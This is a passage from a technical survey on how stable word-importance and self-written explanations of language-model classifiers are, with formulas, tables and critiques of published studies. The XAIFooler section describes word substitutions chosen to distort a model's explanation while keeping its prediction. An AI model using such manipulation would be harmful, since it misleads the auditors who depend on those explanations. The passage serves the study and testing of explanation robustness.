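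An analyst can check an encoder before relying on it. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates test cases for this. It converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph, and turns it back into text. For example, "You need to get somebody like Warren" becomes "you don't need to get somebody like Warren". Two people checked 200 of these pairs, and each judged that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. A suitable encoder should place the original sentence closer to a paraphrase in quite different words than to the altered sentence. If an encoder fails this test for negation, analysts should not use it to calculate the denominator for texts with negations.

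### Comparing ranked lists

The numerator is also hard to measure with Pearson's correlation, which needs a score for every word in both texts and a way to pair the words. LIME usually gives people only a short ranked list, and a replaced word cannot appear in the new list.

Suppose the most important words in a review are "film", "dull" and "plot", in that order, and replacing "film" with "movie" in the review changes the list to "movie", "dull", "plot". The simplest comparison is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in either list. The lists share two of four distinct words, so the index is 0.5, although most readers would consider the explanations the same. If "film" and "movie" count as the same word, the lists are identical. The index also ignores order, so "plot", "dull", "film" would get a perfect score against the original list.

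Burger, Chen and Le wanted a measure that gives the top of the list more weight and can handle lists with different words and different lengths. They chose rank-biased overlap, which compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on:

$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B,p)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ contains the first $d$ words of list $A$. The smaller $p$ is, the more the top words count. For the two lists above, the overlaps are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. With $p=0.5$, the score is

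$$0.5\,\big(0+0.5\cdot\tfrac12+0.25\cdot\tfrac23\big)\approx0.21$$

If the replaced word had been third in both lists instead of first, the score would be 0.83. The Jaccard index is 0.5 in both cases. (With this formula, two identical lists of three words score 0.875, not 1, because the remaining weight belongs to ranks that don't exist.)

### LIME without and with an attack

Before attacking LIME, Burger, Chen and Le checked how much its explanations vary when the text stays the same. They ran LIME with between 1,000 and 7,000 random samples and compared the results with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which are much longer. Sinha and colleagues had used only 500 samples, so their results probably overstate the effect of their attack.

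The XAIFooler attack replaces words with neighbours of the same part of speech in a counter-fitted embedding. It keeps a replacement only if it lowers the rank-biased overlap, preserves the predicted class and leaves the text similar enough according to a sentence encoder. It does not replace the top words in the original explanation, since that would automatically change the list.

For film reviews classified by DistilBERT, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five when LIME ran again on the unchanged review, compared with 75% after the attack. LIME's random sampling can therefore account for about two thirds of the words that dropped out after the attack. The attack had a larger effect on tweets, where the share of the top two words that stayed fell from 89% to 71%. The attack also moved the top words further down the list. For the film reviews, the measured shift in their ranks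 rose from 4.9 places to 10.4.

### Measures that exaggerate the change

The measure of similarity can matter more than the attack. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give the example of a patient who describes heartburn and stomach pain. The attack changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remained by far the most important word, but some of the words below it changed places. The similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.75 by rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$, 0.72 by the Jaccard index, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule (which adds up how many places each word has moved), and 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau.

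They then repeated the attack using each measure to guide the search, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell below a threshold. They attacked LIME's explanations of DistilBERT 50 times for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset. Film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computation, so they used only tweets and symptom descriptions.

To make the measures less sensitive, they also gave partial credit for synonyms. Let $M(a)$ be the word in the new list that corresponds to $a$, and let $\mathrm{Syn}$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how close two words are in meaning. The Jaccard index becomes

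$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{Syn}(a,M(a))}{|A\cup B|}$$

An unchanged word scores 1. If "film" and "movie" also score 1, the weighted index for the example is 3/4, because the denominator still counts them as different words. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) suggests subtracting one from the denominator for each such pair, which gives 3/3, a full match. The paper's main experiments do not appear to use this correction.

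The table shows the share of successful attacks at a 50% threshold, first with exact matching and then with credit for synonyms. Burger and colleagues measured synonymy by the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

| Measure | Tweets, exact | Tweets, synonyms | Symptoms, exact | Symptoms, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
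| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.7$ | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

With exact matching, the same explanation method on the same model looks very unstable under one measure and quite stable under another. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau and the Jaccard index exaggerate instability and that rank-biased overlap is a good compromise. But a measure can also be too lenient. They describe rank-biased overlap with $p=0.9$ as coarse, since it registers few successes except at the loosest threshold.

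The near-perfect success rates for Kendall's tau are weak evidence about the real measure, because both 2025 papers use a different formula. The real Kendall's tau looks at every pair of words and counts how many pairs have changed order, while the papers' formula counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words. If the last of ten words moves to the top and the others keep their order, every rank holds a different word, so the formula gives a similarity of zero, even though only 9 of the 45 pairs have changed order.

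### The cost of counting synonyms

In Burger's example of how synonyms affect the scores, a patient writes about feeling sick and having a rash, and the attack changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". The seven-word lists from before and after the attack share four words, so the Jaccard index is 4/10. Giving credit for synonyms raises it to 0.64, and the corrected denominator would raise it to about 0.91.

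This describes what happened more sensibly, but the credit can also hide real changes. The credit depends on the same kind of embedding that places "good" near "bad", so an explanation could get credit for a word with the opposite meaning. Burger acknowledges that even "good" and "frog" will probably have a similarity above zero. Since the credit is never negative, the weighted Jaccard index is never lower than the ordinary one, however bad the replacement.

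More seriously, the weighted version of Spearman's footrule ignores how good a synonym is when it has the same place in the list as the original word. The measure divides the number of places a word has moved by its synonym score, so that a poor synonym counts as a bigger move. But "worried" and "alarmed" are both third in their lists, so the result is zero for any positive synonym score. "Frog" in third place would also count as a perfect match. This flaw probably explains part of the fall from 83% to 2%.

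A check with the dictionary WordNet also suggests that something is wrong. WordNet recognises fewer synonyms than the embeddings do, so using it should make the explanations look less similar. For the Jaccard index on tweets, the average similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.51, as expected, but for Spearman's footrule it rose from 0.61 to 0.79.

The choice of synonym score matters a great deal for the Jaccard index, although Burger concludes that it does not seem particularly important. Averaged over the four thresholds, 54% of the attacks on tweets succeeded with exact matching, 34% with synonyms defined by WordNet, and 1% with the original embedding. The last two figures support very different conclusions about LIME.

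The search also ignored synonyms. It looked for texts that lowered the ordinary measure, and Burger added the credit for synonyms afterwards because repeating the attacks would have taken more than a month of computation. An attack aimed at the weighted measure would probably succeed more often, so the low rates in the table do not show that LIME is safe.

Finally, a success rate does not measure how much the attack damaged the text. In one example from Burger and colleagues, a patient with headaches has tried painkillers without much relief. To lower the similarity to the 30% level, the attack had to change "having headaches" to "assuming headaches" and produce the phrase "they don't appears to aiding much". Dividing by a text distance would give such a success less weight, provided the encoder's output reflects the damage.

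## Typos, rewording and translation as tests of language models

Most changes to real text are accidental or harmless, unlike the replacement words an attacker picks to disturb an explanation. People mistype, leave words out and rephrase. Average-case tests for text imitate these edits and measure how often the explanation changes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Workday, which makes finance and HR software, in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. The test was meant for companies that can query a model but can't access its gradients, and that have to justify its decisions to auditors. They report that in their own applications, auditors objected to the explanations of risk flags because correcting a typo significantly changed the stated reason.

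### The flip rate

Zhang and colleagues explain each prediction by leaving out one word at a time. The importance of word $w_i$ is the resulting fall in the probability of the originally predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(w_i;x)=P(\hat{y}\mid x)-P(\hat{y}\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without $w_i$. If a model assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.60 without the word "superb", then "superb" has an importance of 0.35. The flip rate is the share of texts whose most important word changes after an edit.

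The experiment used six kinds of edit: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, deleting words, shuffling words within a short window, replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, and translating the text into German and back. Each had three severity levels, altering 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words, though back-translation rewrites the whole text, so its severity cannot be set. With 200 texts from each of three datasets and six models, this gave 64,800 pairs of original and edited texts.

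The severities don't always correspond to everyday noise. Editing 20% of the characters means more than one edit per five-letter word, counting the space after it, which is far more than a careless typist would produce. But the number of altered words is rounded down, so a 5% edit to a 19-word sentence from SST-2 alters no words.

Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read the whole text at once and pass the result to a classification layer. The other four are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues prompted the decoders to name a label and used the probabilities of the possible labels.

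| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, same label | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

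On average, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the model kept its label, so changed predictions cannot explain it.

The last column is the Jaccard index between the lists of the five most important words before and after the edit. Two lists that share four of five words score 0.67, so the encoders' lists typically kept almost four. In many of the flips, the leading words probably only changed order, which a user who sees all five highlighted might not notice.

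### Deletions and synonyms

The averages hide very large differences between the kinds of edit:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

For the two character edits, Zhang and colleagues report only that the decoders' flip rates were 72% to 74% lower than the encoders'. The overall averages imply rates of roughly 0.6 for encoders and 0.15 for decoders.

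Both families would therefore have appeared stable and almost equal in a test using only synonyms and translations. The figure of 0.470 is specific to this mixture of edits, and a company whose users mostly rephrase would need to test a different mixture.

The edits with high flip rates are also the most likely to justify a new explanation. If an edit deletes "superb", for example, the model has to rely on something else. Deleting 5%, 10% or 20% of the words removes any given word about 12% of the time on average, so even a perfect explanation would have a flip rate of around 0.12 on longer texts, which is not far below the decoders' 0.198.

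### Positions or words

The formula for the flip rate, as printed, may count many more flips than that. It defines the top word as the index $j$ with the highest importance, and then checks whether the index is the same in both texts:

$$\mathrm{top}_1(x)=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{Imp}(w_j;x)$$

In "The film was truly superb", an explanation might rank the fifth word, "superb", as the most important. If "truly" is deleted, "superb" becomes the fourth word. The formula compares positions, so it counts a flip even though the explanation still highlights "superb".

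In long texts this would happen almost every time. Deleting 5% of a 220-word review removes 11 words. A word in the middle keeps its position only if all 11 come after it, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 2,000. If the program follows the formula, much of the encoders' 0.834 could come from words that only changed position.

If the program compares the words themselves, synonym edits should change the top word in about 5% to 20% of cases, because they replace that share of the words and should replace the top word about as often as any other. Yet the flip rate for synonyms was at most 0.03. The program may compare positions instead, which fits this result better because a synonym stays in the same place, or the edits may have replaced far fewer words than intended. The low rate for back-translation is hard to explain whether the program compares words or positions, because translation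 usually changes both the words and their number. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the text these edits changed.

If the program does compare positions, the decoders' low flip rate for deletions also needs an explanation, because their top words would have to lie very near the beginning of the text. The rule for ties, which selects the leftmost of equally important words, could produce this. If a decoder's confidence in its label is so high that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, every word has an importance of zero, and the rule selects the first word both before and after the edit. The flip rate would then be zero even though the explanation had identified no important word.

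Zhang and colleagues recognise that very confident predictions could distort the comparison. They checked for this by leaving out cases where the label changed, but this doesn't address the problem, because predictions whose label stays the same can still be very confident. Counting the texts with ties would address it.

### Architecture, size and age

The comparison also confounds architecture with size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Even the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. Among the decoders, the flip rate was 44% lower in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that size matters. Separating the two factors would require testing small decoders or large encoders.

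To three decimal places, RoBERTa kept its label in 100% of cases on all three datasets, even though some edits altered a fifth of the characters. Zhang and colleagues call stable labels with unstable explanations an "inconsistency paradox". But a classifier that gave every text the same label would also score 100%, and its word importances would be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on these datasets, which could rule out this explanation.

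They also tried LIME on 180 examples with BERT, and LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leaving out words. BERT's explanations are therefore unstable under a second method too, though some of LIME's flips will be sampling noise. They did not run LIME on a decoder, so they measured the gap between the families with only one explanation method.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the four decoders from 2024. The results are useful for a company choosing among these models, but they can't show how stable explanations of the strongest models of late 2026 are. Zhang and colleagues recommend 70-billion-parameter decoders where regulators require consistent explanations, at 636 times the cost of BERT. (That figure is simply the ratio of the parameter counts.)

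### Rare failures and directed searches

A flip rate of 0.03 for synonyms seems to contradict the attacks that used synonyms to overturn explanations of similar models. The two results are compatible, because an attack tries many replacements and keeps the most damaging. If a random replacement changes the top word 3% of the time, and an attack tries 15 synonyms for each of four words, the chance that at least one of the 60 versions changes it is

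$$1-0.97^{60}\approx0.84$$

This assumes that every text is equally fragile and that the attempts are independent. If the flips are concentrated in a few texts, the attack will succeed less often. The attacks are also usually scored on changes across the whole ranking, which are easier to cause than a change at the top.

Burger and Chen measured how far the top words' ranks shifted in LIME's explanations of BERT, using the same reviews for each test. The shift was 5.66 places when they reran LIME on the unchanged review, 6.80 after random replacements, and 11.44 after a directed search. Random replacement therefore added about one place to the sampling noise, and the search added nearly six.

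Paraphrasing whole texts also seems to have a modest effect on average. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that a stability score for BERT's attributions on SST-2 fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Classifications of sentiment and news topics are easy to explain because a reader can guess which words matter. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) covers a task where few people can guess this. It applies SHAP, LIME and Anchor to the decisions of three detectors. Anchor returns a short list of words as a rule for the prediction. Two of the detectors are versions of RoBERTa, one trained on answers by ChatGPT and the other on text by GPT-2. The third, DetectGPT, needs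 no training but gives slightly different results each time it runs.

For each of 305 documents, they made five versions, each with one randomly chosen token replaced by text from T5, a small language model. All five had to keep the original label. Random replacement words would not have worked because they changed the detectors' label for machine-written documents to human.

They then compared the six explanations on the parts the texts had in common, which avoids the problem of words without counterparts. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

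$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the scores that different explanations give to the same word, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to words at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the average squared difference. If two explanations give three words the scores $(0.6, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, 0.1, 0.3)$, alpha is about 0.92. If the second set is $(0.1, 0.6, 0.2)$, alpha is about −0.49. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

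The table shows the results of this test, preceded by the average agreement between five runs on the same document:

| Method | Same text, repeated runs | Edited text: ChatGPT detector | Edited text: GPT-2 detector | Edited text: DetectGPT | Edited text: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.896 | 0.812 | 0.081 | 0.596 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.478 | 0.439 | 0.265 | 0.394 |
| Anchor | 0.160 | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
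| Random scores | −0.167 | −0.137 | −0.137 | −0.144 | −0.139 |

SHAP was the most stable on average, but its average is not representative of any of the detectors, because its explanations agreed well for the two versions of RoBERTa and hardly at all for DetectGPT. SHAP's agreement on DetectGPT was only 0.084 even when the text stayed the same, so the detector's own randomness is enough to explain the low score without the edits.

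Explanations from LIME and Anchor were more similar before and after an edit than between runs on identical text. An edit can't remove sampling noise, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the edited versions shared a random seed. The figures for edited text may therefore overstate how stable both methods are in practice.

### Explanations that ought to change

A method that gives every text the same explanation passes any test that checks only whether explanations are similar. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added a test of contrastivity, which requires sufficiently different explanations for similar texts with different labels.

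To make such pairs, they cut tokens from the end of a document, one at a time, and had the language model OPT-350m write a new ending. They stopped as soon as the detector changed its label, and discarded the pair if more than half the document had changed. Since the beginning is the same in both versions, they expected the explanation of the new label to point to the new ending.

They checked this by testing whether the new ending has a higher average importance for the new label than the old ending had, and whether it has a higher average importance than the shared beginning. SHAP passed these checks for 80% and 77% of the pairs, LIME for 60% and 59%, and random scores for about half. Anchor passed one check for 51% of the pairs and the other for 29%, but the main results and the appendix swap the labels of the two checks, so it is unclear which result belongs to which check. A method that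 gives every word the same score would fail both.

The expectation behind the test is reasonable but not always correct. The label may have changed because cutting the old ending removed evidence, in which case the shared beginning may deserve more credit than the new ending. Contrastivity scores, like stability scores, are therefore best used to compare methods.

Schoenegger and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged label is only a proxy for whether the detector treats two texts as similar, so their test of edited texts may understate how stable the methods are.

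They also asked 36 people to predict a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. Participants rated LIME's explanations the most useful, but their accuracy fell from 74% to 64% after they saw them. With SHAP, accuracy rose from 76% to 78%, which could easily be chance. SHAP's explanations were more stable, but they did not clearly help users.

### Explanations that models write themselves

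Language models can also explain their answers in words, often with a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps written before the answer. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) test whether a model behaves as its written reasoning implies. They call this self-consistency, which differs from the consistency between repeated runs that Schoenegger and colleagues measured.

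Earlier tests inserted a mistake into a question or a reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. Le and colleagues object that many of these mistakes should not change the answer. In one example, a chain of thought about what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove includes the statement that bacon is a type of meat. Replacing "meat" with "vegetable" changes the meaning of the statement a lot but has little bearing on whether the bacon burns, so it is not an error for a model to keep its answer.

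They therefore rate each edit from 0 to 3 for its effect on the reasoning. An edit rated 0 leaves the reasoning intact, and one rated 1 might interfere with it slightly. A 2 means the original answer loses much or all of its support, and a 3 means the support clearly shifts to another listed answer. For instance, one question asks for the mass of 25 grams of salt mixed with 1,000 grams of water. Changing the water to 500 grams is rated 2 because the new answer, 525 grams, is not listed.

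A person rated 96 edited questions and 96 edited chains of thought. The language model Gemini 3 Flash rated them too, using the same criteria and some examples, and its ratings correlated with the person's at 0.89 for both. The cosine distance between embeddings correlated with the person's ratings at −0.10 and −0.06 respectively, so it was useless for this purpose. Even a perfect measure of how much a text's meaning has changed would not show whether the change matters for the question, which is a more serious problem for embedding distances than their weakness with negation.

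The ratings are less reliable in the middle of the scale. When a second person rated 18 edits of each kind, they agreed well with the first on edits to questions, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For edits to reasoning that the first person had rated 1 or 2, kappa was only 0.19.

Le and colleagues then had Gemini rate the edited reasoning steps from an earlier study. More than half were weak, rated 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% were rated 3. An answer that stays the same after a weak edit is poor evidence that the model ignores its own reasoning.

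They also use the term flip rate, but theirs counts changed answers, whereas the Workday study counts changed explanations:

$$\mathrm{FR}(s)=\frac{\text{edits of strength } s \text{ that change the answer}}{\text{all edits of strength } s}$$

A self-consistent model should have a high $\mathrm{FR}(3)$ and a low $\mathrm{FR}(0)$. Le and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. Strong edits to the question usually changed the answer, but edits rated 0 also changed it, in many cases more than 20% of the time. One question compared the weight of a litre of feathers with that of a litre of iron nails. When the edit increased the nails to two litres, the model's answer changed from the feathers weighing less to the feathers weighing more.

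Edits to the reasoning had a weaker effect than edits to the question. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, strong edits to the question changed 84% of the answers, and strong edits to the reasoning changed 29%. In one example, the reasoning described a red giant as larger and cooler than it was earlier in its life. After an edit changed this to "smaller and hotter", the model still chose the answer that described the star as cooler.

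The low $\mathrm{FR}(0)$ for edits to reasoning is thus ambiguous. A model may keep its answer because it correctly treats the paraphrase as equivalent, or because the reasoning has no effect on its answer. To distinguish these cases, Le and colleagues subtract $\mathrm{FR}(0)$ from $\mathrm{FR}(3)$, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0. The results vary widely. On sports questions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 96 percentage points for edits to reasoning and 13 for edits to questions. Le and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some of the questions, and advise comparing models only on the same kind of edit. The figures for strong edits to reasoning also rest on few examples.

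In the main test with edited questions, the models answered without writing any new reasoning, though letting them reason first gave similar results. Le and colleagues used the original chain of thought to create and rate the edits, but did not show it to the models. The test therefore measures whether an answer changes when the explanation implies that it should, and never compares two explanations. This makes it closer to a test of faithfulness than of stability. Le and colleagues note that a model can still pass by reaching the same answers through different internal reasoning.

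### Comparing written explanations

Directly testing the stability of written explanations requires a way to compare them. Attributions are easier to compare because they give each word a number. Two written explanations can express the same reason in different words, as with "the applicant's income is too low" and "earnings fall short of the requirement", or opposite reasons in nearly the same words.

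One way to avoid this is to ask the model for scores, which can be ranked and compared like any other attribution. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked language models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing and to score the importance of each field or word. Across three models and ten datasets, the scores were often unstable when the prompt style changed. The prompt also did not specify how to calculate the scores, and the models gave largely inconsistent accounts of how they had done so, which means equal scores may not be comparable.

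Comparing prose by its embeddings can hide almost any change. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases a medical question three times, measures how similar each of the model's explanations is to an expert's, and subtracts the variance of the three similarities from 1. If two explanations each have a similarity of 0.87 and the third is nonsense with a similarity of 0.32, the variance is about 0.07 and the score is still 0.93. Three explanations that give different reasons but are equally similar to the expert's would score a perfect 1.

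The similarity scores are also unreliable. Shailya and colleagues report that a blank explanation scored 0.31 for similarity to an expert's, and that an irrelevant passage about software scored 0.88 for similarity to an explanation about broken ribs. Their accuracy measure corrects for this by checking for shared medical terms, but their stability formula uses the raw scores.

*RobustExplain* (Zhang and Friedman, 2026) compares written explanations by meaning, keywords, structure and length. A language model explained why it had recommended a product, then explained the same recommendation again after changes to the customer's history, such as stray clicks or missing entries. Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?* reports an average consistency across four models of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.6 for meaning alone. The largest model was about 8% more stable than the smaller ones.

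These figures can't be compared with the flip rates for word importances. A model that rephrases the same reason also loses points for keywords and structure, so a score of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the explanations gave a new reason. Severe changes to the history disrupted the explanations only about 1.7% more than mild ones, as one would expect if much of the variation came from the model wording its explanation differently each time. Running the model repeatedly on an unchanged history would show how much of the variation arises this way.

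Repeated runs matter more for written explanations than for those produced by leaving out words, which are the same every time if the model's probabilities are fixed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that evaluations should not treat a single run as definitive, and should measure sensitivity to prompt wording separately. They add that two texts that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for a language model, since removing a comma can change its answer. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer, so the test may alter the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

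More capable models also seem to be affected by irrelevant context. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to rate how aversive they found their situation. All four reported less aversion after calling a tool named "reset_state", although only the framing had changed, not their functional state. The average rating from Opus 4.5 fell from 4.00 to 2.55. These ratings describe a state rather than explain a prediction, but they show how far a model's account of itself can shift when nothing relevant has changed.

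## Checking whether the prediction survives when words are added

Comparing explanations of two different texts requires a measure of distance between the texts and a way to match their words. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) need neither in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They treat an explanation as a set of selected features, hide everything else, and check whether the model's prediction changes when they reveal more of the same input.

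In one of their examples, a vision transformer classifies a photograph as a goldfish. When they kept only the quarter of the image that SHAP scored highest, the label was still "goldfish". When they revealed one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels, the label changed to "axolotl". The selected quarter was therefore a sufficient reason for the "goldfish" label only while that patch stayed hidden.

The idea suits text because each word is either visible or hidden. The distance between two masks is the number of positions where they differ, so the test needs no embedding or sentence encoder. It also needs no synonyms, because every added word comes from the original text.

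### Adding words and taking them away

Let $\alpha$ be the mask with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for the others, and let $x\odot\alpha$ be the text with the unselected words hidden. Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the selected words alone receive the same label as the full text. They call it stable if

$$f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\quad\text{for every }\alpha'\succeq\alpha$$

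where $\cong$ means that the labels are the same and $\alpha'\succeq\alpha$ means that $\alpha'$ keeps all the selected words and possibly others. The full text is one of these masks, so a stable explanation is always consistent.

Checking this directly becomes infeasible for longer texts. A text of 20 words with 5 selected has $2^{15}=32{,}768$ such masks, and a text of 100 words with 25 selected has about $4\times10^{22}$. Xue and colleagues therefore define two weaker properties. An explanation is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ words to the selection never changes the label. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if removing up to $r$ unselected words from the full text always gives the same label as the selection alone.

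Together, the two can cover every mask. With 15 unselected words, a radius of 7 for each is enough, because every mask either adds at most 7 words to the selection or leaves out at most 7 words of the full text.

### A Lipschitz condition on masks

To prove either property without checking every mask, Xue and colleagues use a Lipschitz condition. The function is now the model's score for a class, $g(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the input is the mask:

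$$|g(\alpha)-g(\alpha')|\le\lambda\,\|\alpha-\alpha'\|_1$$

The last factor counts the words on which the two masks differ. Any model satisfies this condition with $\lambda=1$, since a score cannot change by more than 1, but that value is useless because a single word could still overturn the prediction.

Multiplicative smoothing lowers the constant. It makes many copies of the masked text, keeps each remaining word in each copy with probability $\lambda$, and averages the scores that the original model $h$ gives to the copies:

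$$g(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x\odot\alpha\odot s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the random mask. Suppose $\alpha'$ adds two words to $\alpha$. The model receives the same text in both cases unless $s$ keeps at least one of the added words, which happens with probability at most $2\lambda$. When the texts differ, the score changes by at most 1, so the average score changes by at most $2\lambda$. By the same argument, adding $r$ words changes the average by at most $\lambda r$ for any model.

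The radius follows from the two highest class scores, $g_A$ and $g_B$. Adding $r$ words can lower the first by at most $\lambda r$ and raise the second by at most $\lambda r$, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2\lambda r$. The label is safe as long as the gap stays positive, which gives

$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

For scores of 0.8 and 0.1 with $\lambda=0.25$, the radius is $0.7/0.5=1.4$, so the theorem certifies the prediction for one added word. One added word could at worst move the scores to 0.55 and 0.35, but two could move them to 0.30 and 0.60, which would change the label.

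The gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$. That is two words at $\lambda=0.25$ and four at $\lambda=0.125$, however long the text is. Above $\lambda=0.5$ the method certifies nothing, and at exactly 0.5 it certifies one word only if the smoothed model's gap is exactly 1.

The formula for decremental stability is the same, but the scores come from the full text. In this case, the printed theorem omits the condition that the explanation must be consistent, meaning that the selection alone gets the same label as the full text. The condition is needed because the proof shows that removing words preserves the full text's label, while the definition refers to the selection's label. Xue and colleagues check consistency separately in their experiments.

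Gaussian noise, which smooths image explanations, does not work for masks. If noise changes a 0 in the mask to 0.1, the model receives a tenth of the value of a feature that should be hidden.

Averaging over every possible mask would take about a million runs of the model for a text of 20 words. The proof doesn't require words to be kept or dropped independently of each other, though, so Xue and colleagues use a much smaller set of masks. They give each word a fixed position on a circle with 64 points, turn the circle by a random amount, and keep the words that land on a chosen arc, which covers a share $\lambda$ of the circle. Since there are only 64 possible turns, 64 runs give the exact average, and the guarantee involves no sampling error. An unlucky choice of positions could still do harm, for instance by always hiding two important words together, but they did not come across such a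 case.

### What the certificates cost

Xue and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer and ResNet50, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches each. They also tested it on RoBERTa, using tweets labelled by sentiment. They report on the DebugML blog that, when they kept the quarter of each image that SHAP ranked highest and set $\lambda=0.125$, about 20% of the photographs had a consistent explanation with an incremental radius of at least 1% of the image.

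They translate this 1% into about 1,500 features by counting every colour value of every pixel. But the method hides and reveals whole patches, and 1% of 64 patches is less than one patch. The result therefore means that adding one patch was provably safe for at most about 20% of the photographs. The guarantee does not cover 1,500 pixel values scattered over the image.

The true radii are probably much larger than the certified ones. When Xue and colleagues searched for damaging additions on 250 photographs, the prediction often survived until they had revealed up to half of the image, although a search can miss the worst case. Decremental radii were larger than incremental ones, as expected, because a model that receives most of the image is more confident.

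They also counted how many features each explanation method had to select for the result to be consistent and have both radii at least 1. SHAP tended to need the fewest and gradient saliency the most, but they do not consider the differences decisive.

Smoothing reduces accuracy, because the model has to classify inputs with most of their content missing. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, regard this as a serious weakness of the earlier method. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* contains these accuracies, with RoBERTa sorting tweets into four emotions:

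| Classifier | No smoothing | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.727 | 0.398 |

At $\lambda=0.25$, where the method can certify at most two added words, RoBERTa misclassifies most of the tweets, whereas the 2023 work described the loss of accuracy as small. Training may explain part of the disagreement. In 2023 the researchers first trained the classifiers further on masked inputs, while the draft describes the classifiers in its main comparison as off-the-shelf.

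The problem is worse for the explanation than for the full text, because the method hides words twice. If an explanation selects 5 of 20 words and smoothing keeps each with a probability of 0.25, the copies contain an average of 1.25 words. With independent masks, 24% of the copies contain no words. This makes it hard to reach a gap of 0.7 between the top two scores.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. As with SmoothGrad, an auditor examining a lender's existing model would learn about a different model, unless the lender switched to the smoothed one.

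### Counting how often the prediction holds

Jin and colleagues drop the requirement that every addition must preserve the label, and measure how many do. They rename incremental stability "hard stability" and define soft stability through a stability rate:

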